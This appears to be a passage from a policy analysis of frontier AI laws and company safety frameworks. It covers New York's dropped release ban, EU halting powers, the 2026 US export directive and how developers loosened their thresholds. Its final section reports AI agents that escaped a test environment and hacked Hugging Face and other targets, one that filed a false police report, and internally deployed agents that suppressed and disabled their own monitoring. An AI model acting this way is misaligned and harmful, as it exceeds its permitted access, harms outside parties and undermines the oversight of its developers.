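New York's simpler version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included most internal use, so the ban could have stopped a company from giving its own staff a dangerous model. The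 Attorney General could have sought a fine and an injunction before anyone was hurt.

The bill would also have held a developer responsible for harm that someone else inflicted using its model, but only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented it. Neither state's bill defined "unreasonable".

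### Why New York removed its ban

After the legislature passed the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace its entire text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Talks then stalled because she treated this as her best offer and the legislators thought it far too weak. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that in the eventual compromise, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured the new oversight office, but gave up the ban on unsafe releases.

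Hochul's stated objection, that the bill was not specific enough, applies to the ban, because companies could not tell from the text how much risk was too much. But it does not explain why she removed the ban when she could have asked for a definition. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, point to aggressive lobbying by technology companies. Starting the negotiations from California's text, which had no ban, probably mattered too, because legislators then had to negotiate to restore each stricter provision.

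The ban also made up more of what New York lost than Cooley's account implies. Cooley wrote that the original act required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers, but the text Hochul signed does neither, so New York could not have lost either provision.

The ban seems to have been formally in effect for about a week. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March. Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper had already said that nobody in the state government seemed to treat 19 March as the real effective date, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

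### Stopping under one's own criteria

Measure 4.2 of the EU Code is the broadest halting duty now in use. In the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they have determined, using the criteria in their own Frameworks, that its systemic risks are acceptable.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. These duties also apply when the company can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. A developer whose half-trained model is improving quickly at hacking should therefore act before the model reaches a tier the developer cannot yet handle.

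The invented company described earlier has a model that completed 46 of 100 simulated break-ins and reached the third cyber tier once the company added its safety margin. If the company's Framework treats a model in this tier as acceptable only when the company can protect the weights from state-backed thieves, and this protection is three months from ready, the company may not release the model in the meantime. Once the protection works and a new assessment shows that the risk is acceptable, the company can release the model without asking anybody.

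The commitment in Measure 4.2 to restrict or withdraw a model takes effect only when the company itself judges a risk unacceptable. If it wrongly judges the risk acceptable, it has still kept the commitment, and the AI Office would have to challenge its criteria or how it applied them. The words "as necessary" also let the company choose a mild restriction over a withdrawal. A recall would achieve very little once the public has downloaded the model's weights.

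A company that has not signed the Code has made no such promise. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it might struggle to show that it had mitigated a risk if it released the model unchanged. But the article does not explicitly require it to stop.

SB 53 can produce a similar duty indirectly. If a company commits in its framework to suspend training when a model can copy itself to outside servers, continuing to train would be illegal because the act requires the company to follow its framework. But the company did not have to make that commitment, and the act's only penalty for breaking it is a fine. New York's current act works in the same way. The original version expressly allowed injunctions, but the amended section on violations, in the text published by the New York State Senate, mentions only civil penalties. The act preserves remedies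 under other laws, so the Attorney General might be able to use one of those to ask a court for a halt.

### The Commission's power over models on the market

The Commission does not have to accept a company's verdict. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the article says "request", the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply. The procedure can have up to four steps:

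1. The AI Office evaluates the model, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
2. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests anything.
3. During the dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk may offer to take specific measures. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.
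4. Otherwise the Commission may request measures.

Not every case needs all four. The Commission may require safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, even though that is the harsher measure. It requires only that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue that a recall without an evaluation was neither.

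The clause on making developers comply with their obligations is also odd. It names Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but omits Article 55, which imposes the duties on systemic risk. The Act's recital, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes requests to restrict or withdraw a model as a way to enforce "the obligations" in general, which supports a wider reading of the clause. The Commission could also avoid the problem by relying on the separate clauses about safeguards and withdrawal.

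The recital also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, give the company at least ten working days to respond.

Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model under Article 93 all concern its availability on the market, while Measure 4.2 also covers development and use inside the company. If a developer did not release a dangerous model, the Commission would have to justify any intervention under Article 93's clause on safeguards.

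### Registration as a condition of operating

Section 1428 of New York's act is worded like a licensing law. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state until it has registered with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs.

The sanctions are much weaker than the law's wording suggests. After giving notice and holding a hearing, DIGIT may charge an unregistered developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. A full year would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A developer that files but refuses to pay its share can be made to pay the amount it already owed. The section does not let DIGIT order an unregistered developer to stop.

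On top of the daily charge, a company might face a penalty of up to $1 million, which the Attorney General can seek for failure to transmit a document that the act requires. The disclosure statement is arguably such a document. DIGIT also publishes a list of registered developers, so customers could see that a company was missing. But the section gives DIGIT no grounds to refuse a complete and truthful statement, even if the company's model is dangerous. Registration could become a real licence only if the legislature added a safety condition and a power to suspend.

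### What the EU bans outright

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some practices outright, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company cannot avoid these prohibitions by judging the risk acceptable, so they are red lines in the sense used by the campaign for an international agreement.

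However, they would not halt the development of a frontier model. Article 5 bans particular uses of AI systems, so a general-purpose model that could score citizens is legal as long as nobody supplies or uses a system for that purpose. None of its prohibitions targets biological weapons or loss of control. The EU was therefore willing to impose absolute bans for threats to fundamental rights, where it could specify the forbidden conduct, but left developers to judge the catastrophic risks.

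### How models were halted in 2026

In June 2026 the US government got two leading models withdrawn without using any of these laws. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework under which developers could voluntarily let officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed one without authority from a new or existing act of Congress.

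Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to issue a directive barring all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a restricted version of the more advanced Mythos 5. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

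According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

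The halt lasted 18 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

By then the episode had also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think this should become the "long-term default". It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. No order required OpenAI to wait, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

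That think tank is critical of the administration, but others with different politics reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as compulsory preapproval in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it an arbitrary form of after-the-fact licensing, and suggests that the directive had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with fear of the model.

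The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. A developer preparing a release therefore cannot look up what would lead the government to intervene. Under Article 93, by contrast, the Commission must at least follow a published procedure.

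Other halts in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI has signed the EU Code, so Measure 4.2 might have required it to stop if it had judged the risk unacceptable. But OpenAI would have made that judgement itself, and it also decided when to resume.

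Anthropic paused some of its work without a preceding incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but continued smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, so a pause by a single company may do little to delay them.

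### The case for a statutory ban

Atleson calls a duty not to release a dangerous model "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe its risks. For example, the hypothetical company Alder released a model that could help science graduates make a pathogen, yet still complied with its vague framework. A ban like New York's would have given the Attorney General a case against the release itself.

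A ban would also help companies that want to be careful but, like Anthropic, will not commit to waiting if their competitors go ahead. Such a company loses less by waiting if the law requires its competitors to wait too.

Supporters can also cite the events of June to argue that governments will sometimes stop a model that frightens them, and that without a suitable statute they will use whatever power they have. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so the Commerce Department's directive named foreigners, but American hospitals and banks lost the models too. Anthropic said that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

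The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of checks on the president. Those safeguards would matter for a ban too, since an official who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company or favour its rival.

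The last argument for a ban is that, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the harm if capabilities jumped suddenly. Laws that allow penalties only after a disaster are of little use if the disaster is very large.

### Whether "unreasonable risk" can be applied before harm occurs

The main objection to a ban is that nobody can say in advance which releases it forbids. American courts often explain negligence with a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. The formula requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's severity. Past cases give a rough probability for car accidents or factory fires, but there are no past cases of an AI-assisted pandemic.

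Suppose a two-month delay to a release would cost a company $200 million but let it strengthen its filters, and that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm. If the delay reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would be worth $1 billion, and releasing the model early would be unreasonable. With a reduction of only a tenth of a point, the delay would be worth $100 million, less than its cost, and early release would be reasonable. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about an attack that has never happened, so whether the release was legal would depend on which expert the court believed.

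But a court could sometimes find a developer's conduct unreasonable without estimating the chance of an attack. Alder, for example, had a test result showing that its model gave serious help with a pathogen, and it added a simple filter when stronger ones existed. The reasonableness standard would work in flagrant cases like this but become unreliable in closer ones.

SB 1047 listed factors for judges to consider, such as whether the developer followed its safety protocol and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models. But these factors concerned whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", while the ban depended on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. A company might take every known precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release, and the bill did not make clear how much those precautions would count in the company's favour.

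The dispute over Fable shows that comparing a developer with other companies is also difficult. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on sale, and that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. If a court accepted comparability as a defence, all developers could keep lax safeguards and each could defend itself by pointing to the others. But treating any jailbreak as proof of unreasonable risk would, by Anthropic's reckoning, halt nearly all new releases.

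The bans' vagueness is a weaker argument for the laws that replaced them, because those laws are also vague. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" in their definition of catastrophic risk let companies leave out risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. New York replaced an uncertain standard that could have counted against developers with another that mostly helps them.

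The state might also not know enough to act in time. New York's original bill would have required a company to send the Attorney General its safety protocol before a release, but only to keep its test results on file. SB 1047 let developers submit their assessment of the possible harms up to 30 days after a release. So in most cases a court could have issued an injunction only once the model was in use. That might be early enough to prevent a catastrophe, unless the company had published the weights.

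Both bans also exempted training and evaluation. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so a ban on unsafe releases would probably not have applied. Other parts of SB 1047, such as the duty to build a shutdown capability before training, were more relevant to this kind of incident.

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* opposes government vetting, prefers standards that emerge from practice, and warns that licensing could become a barrier that protects established companies. That concern applies less to a ban like New York's, under which a newcomer would need no permission and would be covered only after spending more than $100 million on computing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but recommends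 that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

Most of the uncertainty comes from leaving courts to decide what "unreasonable" means one lawsuit at a time. An agency could reduce it by specifying tests and the results that would make a release presumptively unreasonable, and by updating them as models and safeguards change. The general ban would still apply to flagrant cases that the tests didn't cover. New York's 2025 bill included the ban but gave no agency the power to write such tests, while its 2026 act lets an agency write rules but contains no such ban.

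## Whether a developer may move its own threshold

A developer covered by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU Code may loosen a threshold in its own framework without any authority's approval. It must disclose the change and give reasons. The EU Code also requires the revised framework to meet a minimum standard, which gives officials some basis for objecting.

### The rules on amendments

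SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. New York's amended act has the same rule. SB 53 does not define "material" or set a standard for an adequate justification, and no agency has to review the justification.

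A company that considers a change immaterial does not have to justify the change. If the company is wrong, the state may never find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The framework must also describe how the company approaches "revisiting and updating" it. A company could use this part to bind itself, for example by promising 60 days' notice before it loosens any threshold. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53, but the company could instead delete the promise and publish its reasons.

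In the EU, Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to give each update to its Framework a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the text changed. Once a model is on the market, the company must reassess the Framework every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. One such ground is that a model's capabilities are likely to change materially. In the assessment, the company looks 12 months ahead and must list and explain any departures from its Framework.

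After an update, the Framework must still be "at least state-of-the-art". Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days after the company confirms it. The public sees less than in California, where the company must publish the new framework and the justification.

Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter than California's on timing, because the company promises to publish any new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board must also approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

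### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

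Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment in February 2026 and introduced the industry-wide recommendations, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

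The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker. Neither applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is where a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic the most. Anthropic clarified in an April revision that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

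The change would have been lawful even if the promise had been part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework. The law lets a developer abandon a commitment openly, and Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 ensured that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, so it still promises under Measure 4.2 to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. That measure makes no exception for developers whose competitors are careless. Anthropic could try to account for competitors in its acceptance criteria by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from models already on sale, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

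Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed a training run and suspended general releases. Amodei called these measures voluntary and unilateral, which means Anthropic can end them when it likes. He proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

### Thresholds that moved as models came closer

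Anthropic has also changed its threshold definitions. In 2025 its policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold.

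The remaining threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lengthened this definition and made it harder to meet in one respect. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

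Suppose AI tools keep progress at its earlier pace, and without them it would have slowed to half that. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but the July definition isn't met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect it. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made it when its models were close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision, was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

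Anthropic could still meet the threshold under the July wording, which counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. On 10 November, it determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two findings are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

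Some revisions are hard to classify as looser or tighter. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help, for instance, a moderately resourced team with expert support, and the potential damage had to be far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to replace expertise that only a small number of specialists have. That makes the threshold harder to reach, but the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes it easier to reach.

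Timing raises more suspicion when a change clearly reduces what the company has to do. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model made little difference.

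Anthropic made another, less noticeable change in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level of danger by the time it built models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's version history did not explicitly highlight the change, although a linked document comparing the versions discussed it. SB 53 now requires a company to publish its justification "clearly and conspicuously", and a note in a linked comparison might not meet that requirement.

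### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

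This clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards without amending its policy. If an SB 53 framework contained such a clause, a company that used it could argue that it had followed its framework without modifying it, and so did not have to publish a justification within 30 days. The company would still have to keep the promises attached to the clause.

The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. SB 53 would allow this because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. But the EU Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI has to cover it in its separate compliance documents.

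By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. Two months earlier, the final EU Code had listed harmful manipulation as a risk that every signatory must consider. The timing suggests that the Code influenced Google, but does not prove it. Version 3.0 also covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. However, the February 2025 version had warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

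The laws have had a clearer effect on how companies organise their documents than on individual thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for legal compliance. In its changelog, Anthropic does not cite a law as the reason for any revision of its voluntary policy.

All these documents were voluntary, and some of the changes came before the laws applied. If the same changes were made to a binding framework, every one would be lawful in California and New York as long as the company published it with a justification in time. The EU Code would treat them differently:

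| Revision | Before | After | Under the EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only at "medium" risk or lower | Safeguards may change if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Allowed only if the company can still show that the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only insiders working for a state | Also excludes other sophisticated insiders | Doubtful, because the company's security goal must address insider threats |
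| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for manipulation | Required in some form |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A commitment to delay only in certain competitive situations | Cannot replace the promise in Measure 4.2 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could fit two years of past progress into one | Progress doubles and seems likely to accelerate further | Allowed if the new tier is measurable and the company justifies it |

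### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Scoring a framework before and after a revision could show whether the revision weakened it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. They covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies did not specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, so most had no such commitment to withdraw.

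The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company frameworks with Measure 4.1 of the EU Code. It summarises the measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which is stricter than the final text. The Code requires measurable tiers but lets a company decide in other ways whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. A framework could therefore satisfy the Code without meeting the requirement in the institute's summary.

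Grades also go out of date quickly. The institute's table, from November 2025, covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version three months later and had revised the policy four more times by July. To tell whether a company was improving, a grader would have to apply the same criteria to each new version. METR keeps a comparison of twelve companies' policies, but it describes their common elements instead of scoring them.

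### Learning and retreat

A company's first thresholds are guesses, and some turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, the company decided that the abilities it had described did not warrant its stricter safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. A law that prevented such corrections would keep early mistakes in force and discourage companies from setting thresholds before they understood the danger.

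The same update shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from a retreat. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of its three-monthly tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that under the shorter interval its teams had to test often instead of improving their methods. That may well be true, but the change also made the rule easier to keep. Under SB 53, the delay could have been a violation, but Anthropic would have needed only to publish a justification for the extension.

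Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the February rewrite, which he led at Anthropic. He says the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that the policy gave the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible. He also says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which makes it less likely that the difficult assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before the rewrite caused it.

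A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic's employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, and calls this "drastically different" from following it only if every other company does the same. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

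The critics are right that this change was different from the earlier corrections. Anthropic downgraded its threshold for self-copying models after learning more about the danger of those abilities. When it dropped its promise to pause, it cited how competitors might behave and did not claim that the models had become safer. That may still have been a good reason, and an honest policy is better than a promise the company does not intend to keep. But the change supports the view that a voluntary threshold is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the developer's business.

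### Loosening a threshold the day before

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that completes at least 60 of 100 simulated break-ins until strong filters are ready. On Monday its new model completes 58, and the engineers expect it to pass 60 the next day. The filters will take three more weeks. That evening the board raises the threshold to 80. The model completes 63 on Tuesday, and the company releases it on Wednesday.

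Moving the threshold is probably lawful in California, because SB 53 sets no minimum threshold and imposes no waiting period for changes. The Attorney General could argue that the old framework remained binding until the developer published the new one. The developer could reply that changes can take effect before publication, since the law allows 30 days to publish them. It could avoid the dispute by publishing the new framework before releasing the model.

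The board could have raised the threshold after Tuesday's result instead of on Monday, because the company's framework restricts the release of a model that passes 60. If the board had waited until Thursday, the company would already have broken its framework on Wednesday, and the new version would not undo the violation.

What the company says about the change matters more. If it writes that new research shows 60 break-ins are harmless, but its emails show that the launch date was its only motive, it has probably made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It might also be misleading if it states in a transparency report that the model is "below our threshold" without mentioning Monday's change. But the company could truthfully write that a competitor already sells a similar model, which would count as the justification SB 53 requires.

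New York's rule would have the same result from January 2027, although the state's new office, DIGIT, might be able to require companies to report such changes at once. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could see the dates in the company's records but would have no standard for deciding that 80 was too high.

The company would face more difficulty under the EU Code. It would have to explain in the changelog why it had changed the threshold and justify how the new tier keeps the risk acceptable. It would also have to send the AI Office a Model Report with the test results. If other developers with similar tests started their tiers at about 60, officials could argue that the new Framework was no longer state of the art. But the company would not have to give them access to the Framework until the following Monday, five days after the release.

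The Code also requires a company to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. If this applies to updates, the company cannot release its model on Wednesday under the new threshold. The requirement appears in the measure on creating a Framework, which suggests that it covers only the first version. But signatories accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the requirement would do little for that purpose if a company could avoid it with a last-minute update. The AI Office could settle the question in its guidance.

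A legislature could close the gap and still let companies revise their thresholds as they learn more. A company could tighten a threshold immediately, but a looser one would apply only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it. The company in the example could still argue that 60 was too strict, but it would have to finish the filters before releasing this model.

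## How the duties were enforced in their first year

California's most prominent case against an AI developer in 2026 concerned agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company. The state brought it under consumer protection and nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI, although SB 53 had been in force since January. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

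### The OpenAI incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that use a model and software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but hundreds got out. About 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, and concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

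OpenAI says it learned of the escape only days later, when Hugging Face told it. On 21 July, it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). In a fuller report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

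Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four non-profit groups brought against five developers, cites press reports of several other incidents. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government healthcare database. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia.

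OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but later told California's Attorney General that there had been more than 80, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the state's press release calls these "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts them as losses of control and describes only some as attacks on outsiders.

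### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to Pho, the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights and no known injury |
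| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but with damage far below $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

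The state was right about the first three. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm fell far short of the definition's thresholds. According to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026), the agents did no serious damage. The third clause uses the same words OpenAI used about itself, but if nobody is hurt, a developer can lose control of its models 80 times without having to report any of those incidents under this clause.

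The fourth clause requires no injury, which makes it the most relevant to AI agents that escape. Its exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because the company designed the test to measure hacking ability, not whether the models would deceive it. But the agents may not have deceived OpenAI at all. Getting past a barrier is not necessarily deception, and using false credentials on someone else's website deceives the website's owner, not the developer.

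The state would also have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its two statements on this are hard to reconcile. In September it said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, but in November it told a court that almost anything connected to the internet "could be at risk in a future loss-of-control event". If the November statement is true, an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents is at least some evidence of increased risk.

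A later disclosure fits the fourth clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were interfering with their own developer's oversight. OpenAI could still argue that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and it would be the first to judge whether it did. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company filed one.

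SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in property damage, even if nobody is hurt. That definition helps to determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not change what a company has to report. It would not cover the Hugging Face attack unless the agents had also tampered with a model's weights.

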